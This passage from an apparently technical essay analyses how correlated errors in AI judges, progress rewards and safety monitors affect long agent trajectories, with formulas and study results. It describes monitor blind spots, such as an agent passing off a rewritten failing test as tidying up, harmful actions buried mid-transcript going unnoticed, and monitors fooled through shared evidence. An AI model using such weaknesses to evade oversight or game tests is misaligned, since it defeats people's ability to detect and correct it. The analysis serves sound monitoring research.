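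It might seem that better judges would solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. On 400 of the pairs, their average accuracy was 92%, compared with 63% for the ten-judge panel, but the correlation of their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Other panels gave similar results:

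| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The 21 judges in the last row are different combinations of model and prompt. Their ceiling is 1/0.36 = 2.8, so more combinations of the same sort would add almost nothing. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), which suggests a new family adds more information than a new prompt. But Hossain and colleagues did not find this pattern consistently. On their main dataset, judges from the same family were slightly less correlated than judges from different families.

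These figures describe different judges rating the same item, whereas ρ describes one scorer rating different steps, so they can't simply be substituted for ρ in a trajectory. They are relevant to the obvious remedy of having several judges rate each step, because a panel removes only the errors its members don't share. If all the judges misread the billing request, the shared error remains in full and the noise of a 200-step sum can't fall below 6.3.

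Asking the same judge several times is an even weaker remedy. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested this with 11 judges grading essays. At least 38% of the variation between repeated grades came from the sampling temperature, a setting that adds randomness to a model's output. But setting the temperature to zero changed each judge's average grade by at most 9 points out of 1,000. Repetition therefore averaged out the randomness but left each judge's tendency to grade too strictly or too leniently.

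### Errors that cancel

Negative correlation has the opposite effect, because an overestimate at one step tends to come with an underestimate at another. Designers can build this into the scores. Instead of rating each step by itself, the scorer estimates after each step how much of the task is done, and the reward for a step is the change in that estimate. Writing Φ_t for the estimate after step t, the sum over three steps is

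(Φ_1 − Φ_0) + (Φ_2 − Φ_1) + (Φ_3 − Φ_2) = Φ_3 − Φ_0

When each step's score is the change in an estimate Φ_t, the intermediate estimates cancel in the sum. If η_t is the error in Φ_t, the error of the total is η_T − η_0 for any number of steps.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, use such a reward for agents that inspect images, save notes about them and rely on those notes later. Each task has a graph of subgoals, in which some depend on others. After every action, a program checks which subgoals have valid evidence behind them, and Φ_t is the share that do, with some partial credit for retrieving the right notes. The reward is

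r_t = Φ_t − Φ_(t−1) − c_t

where c_t is a charge for a faulty action, equal to the value of an average subgoal.

Chen and colleagues work out how imperfect checks would affect the reward. If no progress estimate is off by more than ε, the error in the total progress reward is at most 2ε, or ε if the starting value is known exactly. A reward that instead adds up the progress estimates themselves can be off by as much as Tε over T steps. With ε = 0.1 and 200 steps, the maximum error is 0.2 for the progress reward and 20 for the summed estimates.

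The variance formula gives the same result. If the errors in the progress estimates are independent and have equal variance, neighbouring step errors share an η_t with opposite signs, so their correlation is −0.5. Step errors further apart are uncorrelated. The expression in brackets becomes T − (T − 1) = 1, so the total has the same standard deviation as a single step error, whatever T is.

Errors in the charges c_t add up like any other step errors instead of cancelling. Suppose a task has ten subgoals, so each charge is 0.1, and the program wrongly charges 1% of 200 correct actions. The expected total is then 0.2 too low, which equals the entire 2ε limit on the progress part.

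Training on the change in progress worked better than training on accumulated progress. A model with 3 billion parameters fully completed 25.8% of 500 test tasks when trained on the change, against 22.6% with the accumulated version (the 95% interval for the gain runs from 1.0 to 5.6 points). The checks came from a deterministic program rather than a learned scorer, so this result isn't evidence about cancelling errors. The accumulated version is flawed even when every estimate is right, because it rewards the agent again at every step for earlier progress. An agent that reaches 90% at once and then waits until step 200 without answering collects 0.9 × 200 = 180, whereas an agent that advances steadily and finishes the task at step 200 collects 100.5.

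With a learned scorer, the cancellation works only if the system records each estimate once and uses it twice, at the end of one step and the start of the next. If a judge instead rates the state afresh each time, with independent errors of 0.1, the two ratings of the same state no longer match, and over 200 steps the noise of the total is 2.0 instead of 0.14. A judge that directly rates how much progress a step made has the same problem, because its error at one step isn't tied to its error at the next. Discounting also interferes with the cancellation, since it gives the two appearances of Φ_t different weights. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced the general theory of such rewards, in which Φ is called a *potential*. The standard form with discounting gives a reward of γΦ_t − Φ_(t−1), which restores the cancellation. *Length Value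 Model* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee that this form doesn't change which behaviour is best also requires the potential to stay fixed while the agent trains.

*ProgRM* (2025) applies the idea with a learned model for agents that operate graphical interfaces, and rewards progress over the past k steps. If each reward is the current estimate minus the estimate k steps ago, the rewards add up to the sum of the last k estimates minus k times the first estimate. The total error is at most 2kε, which still does not depend on T.

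Because of this cancellation, the total contains no more information than the last estimate. Averaging two hundred independent ratings of the same quantity would reduce the noise to 0.007, but the last progress estimate keeps its full error of 0.1. If a scorer wrongly rates the date bug as fixed at step 200, it gives almost full credit, even if all of its earlier estimates were right.

Designers can remove much of this remaining error by tying the last estimate to a reliable check of the result. In the classical version of Ng and colleagues, the potential is zero once the task has ended, so errors in later estimates drop out completely. *Tev* (2026) sets the potential to 1 when the final check passes. Both *Tev* and *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) keep partial credit for failed attempts. This lets the agent learn from those attempts,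 but their reward again depends on how accurately the system measures progress.

### When large totals are unlikely

The standard deviation describes a typical total. A limit on the probability of an extreme total requires a different kind of result, and the best known is the *Azuma–Hoeffding inequality*. According to *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012), Hoeffding proved it for independent bounded variables and discussed dependent ones, and Azuma later generalised it. The general version doesn't require independence. It requires each error to average zero given everything that came before, which makes the running total a *martingale*. In the form that *On Concentration and Revisited Large Deviations Analysis of Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2011) gives, if no error at step t is larger than d_t in either direction, then

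P(|E| ≥ r) ≤ 2 exp(−r²/(2 × (d_1² + d_2² + … + d_T²)))

If each step's error is at most 0.1 in size, the total error over 200 steps stays within ±3.8 with at least 95% probability. Over 2,000 steps the limit is ±12.1, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps. The inequality uses the largest possible error, not the typical one. If errors are known only to lie between −1 and 1, the limit for 200 steps is ±38.

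"Averages zero given everything that came before" means that someone who knew all the earlier steps and errors still couldn't predict whether the next error would be positive or negative on average. The errors may depend on one another in other ways. For instance, they may grow after the agent prints a long and confusing test log, as long as overestimates and underestimates still balance. The agent may also react to earlier scores. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a textbook, recommends the martingale version for adaptive experiments because the inequality still holds when the process adapts to its own past.

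The condition does rule out correlation, however. If the next error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were, its product with any earlier error also averages zero. The inequality therefore still holds when errors are dependent, as long as the dependence doesn't make the direction of the next error predictable.

When a scorer has a persistent blind spot, its past errors help predict its next one. Suppose the scorer with a shared correlation of 0.1 has no bias, and its errors over the first 50 steps average +0.05. The best linear prediction for the next error is then +0.042, because most of that average must come from the shared error. The errors are predictable even though the shared error averages zero across many trajectories. For example, suppose a judge is too lenient by 0.1 at every step of half its trajectories and too strict by 0.1 at every step of the other half. Its error at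 any given step averages zero, but its total error over 200 steps is always +20 or −20. The inequality doesn't apply here, and using it by mistake would put the probability of a total that large below 10^−43.

An ordinary bias also breaks the condition, and learned step scorers seem prone to one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that existing models consistently rate too many steps as correct. It attributes this partly to the training data. In the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. We can still split each error into a part that is predictable from the past and a part that is not. Azuma–Hoeffding limits the sum of the unpredictable parts, but the predictable parts can add up in proportion to T.

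Some versions of Hoeffding's inequality allow for correlation that fades over time. They apply to *Markov chains*, processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. *Optimal Chernoff and Hoeffding Bounds for Finite State Markov Chains* (2019) describes a bound by León and Perron that multiplies the variance term for independent errors by (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), where λ measures how slowly the influence of the chain's current state fades. *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (2026) derives the same factor with a shorter proof. The error that keeps its sign with probability 95% is such a chain with λ = 0.9, so the factor is 19, the same as in its long-run variance. The 95% limit becomes ±16.7 for 200 steps, where the largest possible total is 20, and ±53 for 2,000 steps, where the largest possible total is 200. As λ approaches 1, the chain hardly ever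 changes state and the factor grows without limit. The bound therefore gives no information about a misreading that lasts for the whole trajectory, for which λ = 1.

The table below collects the results for sums and means, with numerical examples for 200 steps and σ = 0.1. The error limits also assume that no error exceeds 0.1, and the cancelling case assumes that no progress estimate is off by more than 0.1.

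| Result | Does it survive correlation? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total error is at most Tε | Yes, it needs only a limit ε on each error | 20 |
| Expected error of the sum is Tb | Yes | 2.0 |
| Noise of the sum is σ√T | No. It grows as √T with a larger factor if correlation fades, and as T if an error is shared | 1.41 becomes 6.0 (fading) or 6.5 (shared) |
| Noise of the mean is σ/√T | No. It keeps falling if correlation fades, but stops at σ√ρ if an error is shared | 0.007 becomes 0.030 (fading) or 0.032 (shared) |
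| Azuma–Hoeffding inequality | Only for dependent errors that each average zero given the past | ±3.8 with 95% probability |
| Hoeffding inequality for Markov chains | Yes, if correlation fades and the errors average zero | ±16.7 with 95% probability |
| Total of progress changes is off by at most 2ε | Yes, if each estimate is recorded once and used twice | 0.2 |

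## Correlated false alarms and misses

Many monitors give a yes-or-no verdict at each step instead of adding up scores, and one flag is enough to pause the run or call in a person. The result for the whole trajectory then depends on whether at least one step is flagged. Correlated errors usually make that less likely, which means fewer false alarms when the agent has behaved acceptably but more misses when it hasn't.

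### False alarms that cluster

In the running example, the monitor wrongly flags 1% of acceptable steps. If these false alarms are independent, the probability that an acceptable 200-step trajectory has no flags is 0.99^200 = 0.134. So 87% of acceptable trajectories contain at least one false alarm.

Now suppose the monitor's only error is that it sometimes flags emptying a temporary folder as destructive, and that 10% of projects involve such a folder. It flags 10% of the steps in those projects and none elsewhere. The average is still 1% per step, or two false alarms per trajectory, but at most 10% of trajectories contain any, with about 20 in each.

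The correlation behind this change is modest, at about ρ = 0.09. This is the variance of the false-alarm rate between trajectories (0.0009) divided by the variance of a single yes-or-no verdict (0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099).

The average error and the correlations between pairs of steps were enough to calculate the noise in a sum, but they are not enough to calculate how many trajectories contain a false alarm. Suppose one trajectory in 37 has a false-alarm rate of 19% and all the others have a rate of 0.5%. The average is again 1% and ρ is again 0.09, but now 64% of 200-step trajectories contain a false alarm. This share is different because the monitor now occasionally flags the ordinary trajectories, which it never did before.

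False alarms can also come in temporary bursts. If neighbouring verdicts have a correlation of 0.9 and the average false-alarm rate is 1%, a burst lasts about ten steps, and the chance that a new one starts after an unflagged step is 0.1%.

| False alarms, averaging 1% of steps | Trajectories with at least one, T = 20 | T = 200 | T = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| In bursts of about ten steps | 3% | 19% | 87% |
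| One trajectory in 37 at 19%, the rest at 0.5% | 12% | 64% | 100% |
| One trajectory in 10 at 10%, the rest at 0% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

Bursts only postpone the problem. It takes ten times as many steps to reach 87%, but longer trajectories still get there.

To reduce false alarms, a developer might require three flags in a row before the monitor interrupts anyone. If errors are independent, only 0.02% of acceptable 200-step trajectories would then set off the alarm. If errors come in bursts, 15% still would, compared with 19% under the original rule. Whatever the correlation, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the step rates, Tε. At 1% over 200 steps, that sum is 200%, which is no help because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway. A useful guarantee therefore needs either much stricter thresholds or a different kind of test.

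### Misses that repeat

Suppose the coding agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes, and the change is visible at five later steps. The monitor has a 30% chance of missing it at each of those steps. If the misses are independent, the monitor misses the change at all five steps in 0.3^5 = 0.24% of cases.

But perhaps a fifth of cases fall into a blind spot, for instance because the agent describes the change as tidying up and the monitor accepts the description. Say each look misses 90% of these cases and 15% of the others. The average miss rate is still 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30%. All five looks now miss in

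0.2 × 0.9^5 + 0.8 × 0.15^5 = 11.8%

of cases, almost 50 times as often. Nearly all of these come from the blind spot, where further looks achieve little. It would take 42 looks to do as well as five independent ones.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate the chance that two checks both miss by multiplying the first check's miss rate by the second's miss rate on the cases the first one missed. In their example, the first look misses 30% of cases and the second misses 60% of those, so both miss 18% (0.3 × 0.6), rather than the 9% (0.3 × 0.3) expected if the misses were independent. They expect checks that read the same inputs to miss together, and recommend measuring how often that happens.

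A judge that checks an agent's work can be right most of the time and still miss most of the agent's errors. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, and the judge accepts all the correct results and 80% of the wrong ones, the judge's verdicts are right 92% of the time, but it misses four out of five errors. This pattern would not be surprising if the judge and the agent ran on the same model.

Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with monitors that approve payments. Every reliable way of fooling the monitors relied on a source of evidence that they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that counted votes had to block 7.4% of them to be equally safe.

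One study examined 95 failed runs of systems made of several cooperating agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the trajectory before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. This fits the idea that the agents share a blind spot, but the evidence is indirect. The study included only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents use such evidence in time, and a language model did the annotation.

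### One inequality for both effects

Both results follow from *Jensen's inequality*, the theorem that a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards) has an average value at least as large as its value at the average input.

Let q be the monitor's flag rate in one trajectory. It may differ between trajectories, with an average of ε, but within a trajectory it stays constant and the verdicts are independent. A trajectory with rate q passes T steps without a flag with probability f(q) = (1 − q)^T. This function is convex, since its second derivative T(T − 1)(1 − q)^(T−2) is never negative. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so if we draw the tangent at ε,

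f(q) ≥ f(ε) + f′(ε)(q − ε)

Now average both sides over all trajectories. The last term disappears because q − ε averages zero, which leaves

average of (1 − q)^T ≥ (1 − ε)^T

Acceptable trajectories without any false alarm are therefore at least as common as under independence. For misses, let q be the miss rate of a case and m its average. The chance that all k looks miss is q^k, which is also convex, so the same argument gives

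average of q^k ≥ m^k

Both inequalities describe trajectories on which the monitor gives the same verdict at every step. These are more common when the error rate varies between trajectories. If a monitor stays silent for 200 steps, it is right if the agent behaved acceptably and wrong otherwise. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the chance of at least one false alarm and underestimates the chance that bad behavior goes undetected.

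The proof holds only if the rate is constant within each trajectory, so it doesn't cover bursts. With bursts, the chance of no flag is (1 − ε)(1 − a)^(T−1), where a is the chance of a flag right after an unflagged step. If the correlation is positive, a is smaller than ε, so unflagged trajectories are again more common.

Positive correlation between every pair of steps does not guarantee that series with no flags become more common. For example, a monitor could flag each of two steps independently with probability one half, then flag a third step exactly when its first two verdicts agree. No two of the verdicts are correlated, yet at least one step is always flagged, whereas three independent verdicts would all be negative one time in eight. A small change to the rule makes every pair positively correlated and leaves unflagged series almost as rare. Real scorers are unlikely to behave like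 this, but the example shows that the claim "positive correlation makes unanimous series more common" should be read as a claim about shared rates and persistent states.

### The formula for an agent's own success

The expression (1 − ε)^T also appears in discussions of agents' own mistakes. It is the probability that an agent completes a T-step task if it errs at each step with probability ε, independently, and any mistake ruins the task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that step accuracy is constant and independent, and that the agent never corrects itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that length to about 138 steps.

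Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, but assumed a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task, instead of for each step. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

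Ord added in a footnote that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. Averaging over tasks with different failure rates then makes success decline more slowly than the formula predicts, even if the rate is constant within every task. This is Jensen's inequality again, and it leads to a useful test. Suppose every run has a constant failure rate and the mix of rates is the same at all lengths. If S(T) is the average success rate on tasks of T steps, then

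S(2T) ≥ S(T)²

A success rate below the square means that one of these assumptions is wrong, or that success doesn't require a run without mistakes.

### Reports of a faster decline

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report this kind of faster decline in *Beyond pass@1*. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, with 23,392 runs in total, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. With a standard agent loop, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks (up to five minutes) to 50.5% on long ones (30 minutes to two hours).

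Khanal and colleagues predicted success on long tasks by treating each one as four short tasks that succeed or fail independently. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so it should have completed 0.758^4 = 33.0% of the long ones, but it completed only 22.2%. They attribute such gaps to positive correlation between errors, because an agent that has formed a wrong hypothesis tends to persist in it.

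The decline is less clear than this example suggests. By the same rule, only two of the ten models fall below the prediction on long tasks, and the other, GLM-4.5 Air, does so by about 2 points, with a margin of error of 8.6. On medium tasks, which count as two short ones, six models fall below. The prediction for long tasks also depends heavily on how many short tasks each one counts as. A factor of four fits the software tasks, where a typical short task takes 4 to 6 steps and a long one 15 to 25. In human time, however, long tasks are at least six times as long, and a factor of six lowers the prediction for Qwen3 30B to 19%, below what the model achieved. Average success was also slightly higher on very long tasks (52.1%) than on long ones.

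Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, controlled the number of steps directly and collected 10,664 trajectories from nine models on four kinds of synthetic task, such as tracking account balances or following a hidden chain by calling a tool. A constant failure rate per step fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Within long trajectories, however, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising failure rate.

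That interpretation doesn't follow from the two averages alone. Mittal also reports that agents rarely recover after an error, and in one task a single wrong edit invalidates every later step. Suppose an agent has a constant 2% risk of a first error at each of 30 steps, and every step after that error counts as wrong. Its average accuracy would still fall from 90% over the first ten steps to 60% over the last ten.

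The results for single models are better evidence. On the hidden-chain task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 steps but only 13% of runs with 16. This clearly violates the doubling test, since the square of 87% is 76%. Results for other models were less regular, and Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 7% at 4 steps to 33% at 16.

Averages over several models can hide a steep decline in success over many steps. Mittal gives a mean step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success over 8 steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. The projection probably averages success rates over models and tasks with very different reliabilities. By Jensen's inequality, such an average is higher than the success rate calculated from the average reliability.

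### Does correlation explain it?

If the average error rate stays at ε and success requires a run without errors, correlation from a shared rate or a persistent state makes success more common than (1 − ε)^T. Such correlation therefore can't explain a decline faster than (1 − ε)^T. Qwen3 30B's score of 22.2% instead of 33.0% is a reason to doubt this explanation.

In an appendix, Khanal and colleagues argue instead that positive correlation makes an error-free run less likely than it would be under independence. They infer this from the correct result that positive correlation makes the variance of the number of failed steps grow as T². But if the average number of errors is fixed and some runs have many more, other runs must have fewer. For example, if each of two steps fails 10% of the time and they always fail together, 90% of runs are error-free, compared with 81% under independence.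 The appendix's formula gives at most 75%. Elsewhere in the paper, they state that the chance of failure grows at least in proportion to εe^(ρT). This can't be right either, because the chance of at least one error never exceeds Tε, whatever the correlation.

Wang and colleagues note that a fully correct run can be more or less likely when errors are dependent than when they are independent.

Khanal and colleagues could reply that the average error rate isn't fixed. An agent that has made one mistake may be more likely to make another, so errors would cluster and become more frequent. Sinha and colleagues found direct evidence of this. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost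 perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this comparison, made at least one error within 15 turns more than half the time.

Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. An early error therefore didn't make later turns count as wrong, but accuracy per turn still fell. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which suggests that longer inputs reduce accuracy. It fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them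 less accurate.

Self-conditioning makes errors positively correlated, but it can't reduce the share of error-free runs because it begins only after the first mistake. Suppose the error rate is 1% until the first error and 5% afterwards. The chance of 200 steps without an error is 0.99^200 = 13.4%. But the average error rate over all steps is 3.3%, and using that rate in the same formula gives 0.13%. Estimating error-free success from the average error rate in these runs would therefore understate it about a hundredfold.

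In the running-total task, success also meant making no mistake at any turn. Self-conditioning can't explain the falling success rate, because a run had already failed once its history contained an error. The decline in accuracy that remained with an error-free history can explain it. Self-conditioning may also matter less for newer agents, since Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained.

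### Tasks that forgive isolated errors

The explanation that Khanal and colleagues give works much better if a task can survive a few mistakes. Suppose an agent errs at 10% of steps and fails only if it makes three errors in a row. With independent errors, it completes 200 steps 84% of the time. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, it succeeds only 6% of the time, although the average error rate is the same. The clustered errors that used to leave more runs untouched now do most of the damage. (This is the same effect that let bursts of false alarms defeat the rule of three flags in a row.)

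In many real tasks, an agent can recover easily from some errors but not from others. A coding agent can mistype a command, read the error message and easily try again, but it may never recover from a wrong belief about where the bug is. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker where a repository was. It asked the wrong person, then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

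The software that Khanal and colleagues used to run the agents also penalised persistence by ending a run if the agent made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps. An isolated bad call did not trigger this rule, so correlated errors may have lowered some of their success rates. Success rates by task length are not enough to show this. They would need to measure errors at individual steps and work out which patterns of errors still allow a task to succeed.

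Khanal and colleagues also report that, for GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent had completed the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. They take this as further evidence of correlated errors, but it fits at least as well with long tasks being harder from the beginning. *seqBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning problems with adjustable length, found the same pattern in a more controlled setting. A mistake at step 5, for example, was considerably more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one. Accumulated errors can't explain this difference, because by step 5 errors have had equally little time to accumulate in both problems.

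### Repeated runs of the same task

Running an agent several times on the same task gives more information than a single success rate. If the failure rate is constant within a task, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both runs succeed should equal the chance that a single run succeeds on a task twice as long. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix doesn't change with length and the runs are independent for a given task.

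Agents' success rates decline more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. Ord and others have concluded from this that failure rates fall as a task goes on, but a mix of tasks with different constant rates can produce the same curve. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This suggests that success depends heavily on which task the agent gets.

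Zhao then applied the repeated-run test to METR's public data. In the older of two releases, the five most capable models all had pairs of successes more often than a constant or falling failure rate allows. In the newer release, nine of ten models did in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. Even the stronger result could mean either that the failure rate rises during a task or that difficulty grows faster than human working time. To distinguish between these explanations, Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

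Developers can test whether a monitor raises false alarms more often on longer tasks by comparing trajectories of different lengths. Suppose 60% of acceptable 200-step trajectories pass without a false alarm. If each trajectory has its own constant chance of a false alarm at each step, and the mix of these rates doesn't depend on length, at least 36% of acceptable 400-step trajectories should pass. If only 20% do, the developer can check how many of the 400-step trajectories have no false alarm in their first 200 steps. If 60% have none, the monitor raises false alarms more often later in a trajectory. If the share is already much lower, the longer tasks are harder to judge from the start.

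## What measurements show about scorers on long trajectories

Several groups have compared real scorers on short and long trajectories, mostly by counting misses. Their results vary too much between models to give one rule for how error rates change with length, but they show that a miss rate measured on short transcripts can greatly underestimate the rate on long ones.

### Miss rates in long transcripts

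Length has the largest effect on monitors that read a whole transcript and return a single yes-or-no verdict. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on transcripts in which a coding agent takes a harmful action. The models missed the harmful action 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless activity preceded the same transcripts. Real coding transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000.

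The harmful action is the same in both versions, so the added text must have caused the extra misses. But the ratios alone don't show how high the miss rates are. A thirtyfold increase could be a rise from 1% to 30%, and a twofold increase could be a rise from 40% to 80%. Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts, but they didn't measure the false-alarm rates precisely. So it is hard to tell whether the models are worse at recognising harmful actions in long transcripts or just flag less of everything. Instructions to flag more readily would help mainly with the second problem.

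The position of the harmful action mattered as well as the transcript's length, and the models did worst when the action was in the middle. With 500,000 tokens before it and 100,000 after it, a model that answered without reasoning first caught only 5% of the harmful actions. The performance of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less. More reasoning usually helped, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when all the harmless activity came first, and Opus 4.6 often left the extra budget unused.

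Martin and Roger also tried several remedies. Reminding the monitor after every tool call what to look for helped it catch obvious harmful actions, but not subtle ones with 300,000 tokens before and after them. Training an older model, GPT-4.1, on similar examples greatly improved its results on a test closely resembling the training data, but did not significantly improve them on a harder test.

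Repeated checks worked better. The monitor runs several times during the trajectory and reads everything so far each time, so a harmful action is still recent when the monitor first reads it. More frequent checks caught more but require reading much more text. If all steps are equally long, checking after each of 200 steps means reading about 100 times as much text as a single check at the end, and checking after every tenth step means reading about ten times as much. Each check can also raise a false alarm. At a 2% false alarm rate per check, 20 independent checks would flag 33% of harmless trajectories, although the true figure is probably lower because successive checks read mostly the same text.

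Only some monitors get worse as trajectories get longer. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested seven monitors on synthetic agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, made up of tool calls and their results. Each monitor received two recorded runs of a session and a rule for comparing one value in them, so the task required careful reading more than judgement. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B were almost perfect on short sessions, but they lost up to 39 points of accuracy as sessions got longer and ended barely above chance. The other five stayed about level or improved by up to 9 points. The short-session results did not predict which monitors would fail.

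The average over Xu's seven monitors declined smoothly with length, but no single monitor followed that pattern. If two monitors lose 39 points and five don't change, the average falls by about 11 points, which could easily be mistaken for a mild decline in all seven. Xu's models are older than those in *Classifier Context Rot*, so the split between monitors is more useful than the size of the loss.

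*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared trajectories that naturally differed in length instead of adding text to them. In its benchmark, AgentMonBench, a monitor has to identify decisions that a user should check and point to the evidence. In one part, made up of 100 real coding sessions, the monitor named at least one correct piece of evidence in 66.7% of the shortest third of sessions and 42.2% of the longest third, averaged over three models. In another part, where the monitor has to find altered program code, its score for locating the right lines fell from 0.557 to 0.429. The decline was smaller in a third part of the benchmark.

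These inputs averaged about 54,000 tokens for the coding sessions and 23,000 for the altered code, so monitors may lose accuracy well before 800,000 tokens. The evidence is weaker than in a test with added text because longer sessions may also be harder to judge. Each third has only about 33 examples, so if the three models tend to fail on the same ones, the drop of 24.5 points is only about two standard errors. Sun and colleagues wrote a program that sorts the evidence into related groups before the monitor reads it. The program raised the hit rate in the longest third by 10.8 points, but it helped at the other lengths too, so the gain doesn't show how much of the decline comes from length itself.

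If error rates change with length, some of the earlier formulas need adjusting, because the total bias is still the sum of the per-step biases but may not grow in proportion to T. Suppose the bias starts near zero and rises by 0.0001 at each step. Over 200 steps it averages 0.01 and adds 2.0 to the total, as in the running example. Over 400 steps it adds 8.0, whereas a constant bias of 0.01 would add 4.0. A test at 200 steps alone could not distinguish the rising bias from the constant one.

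### Recall and matching clean runs

*Recall* is the share of faulty trajectories that a scorer flags. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows that a scorer can have high recall without being able to tell faulty trajectories from clean ones. The test uses a simulated customer-support desk where a correct run follows a fixed six-step script. Mohammadi added single faults to correct runs to produce 300 faulty runs, each with a matching clean run.

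One judge, a language model with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four kinds of fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, the reply was identical to the one in the matching run without the fault (the clean run), so the judge had no information about the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, and it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. The difference between the two rates, here zero, is a much better measure of what the judge detected than the first rate alone.

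The rate at which the judge flagged runs wasn't even stable. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the same faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and the difference from the clean runs was still zero. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, had 99% recall because it flagged 397 of all 400 runs. But when the larger model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults of the four kinds and none of 100 clean runs. (With 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.)

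Six-step runs can't show how errors grow with length, but comparing faulty runs with clean ones becomes more important as trajectories get longer. Suppose the monitor in the running example can't detect faults and only raises independent false alarms. It still flags 18% of faulty trajectories at 20 steps and 87% at 200, so someone who looked only at recall would conclude that the monitor improves with length.

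Judges that compare trajectories may be biased toward longer ones. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines a test for this bias. The tester adds redundant repeated steps to a correct trajectory and has the judge choose between the two versions, once in each order. The share of comparisons in which the judge picks the padded version measures the bias.

KC describes this test but reports results only for written answers, not for agent trajectories. A judge with 7 billion parameters preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of comparisons in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Each language had 40 comparisons based on ten original answers, so this is 3 choices in English against 10 in Hindi. The judge also made mistakes when the worse answer wasn't longer. Across all the kinds of damage KC tested, such as missing sentences and wrong numbers, it picked the worse answer in 18.5% of its English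 decisions, not counting ties. Padding therefore doesn't seem to have misled it more than other damage in English, and its error rate on padded answers was above its average only in Hindi. This is weak evidence of a preference for length, and it may not carry over to agents.

### Agreement with people at each step

People have to label individual steps to show where a scorer was wrong, because a verdict on the whole trajectory doesn't reveal this. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 67,000 human labels on the steps of agents that operate desktop software, covering 305 tasks. For each step, people recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it and whether the step completed it. A judge then answered the same questions after reading the whole trajectory, which could include hundreds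 of screenshots.

The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning, to a second person who labelled the steps independently. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give rare answers as much weight as common ones (macro-F1).

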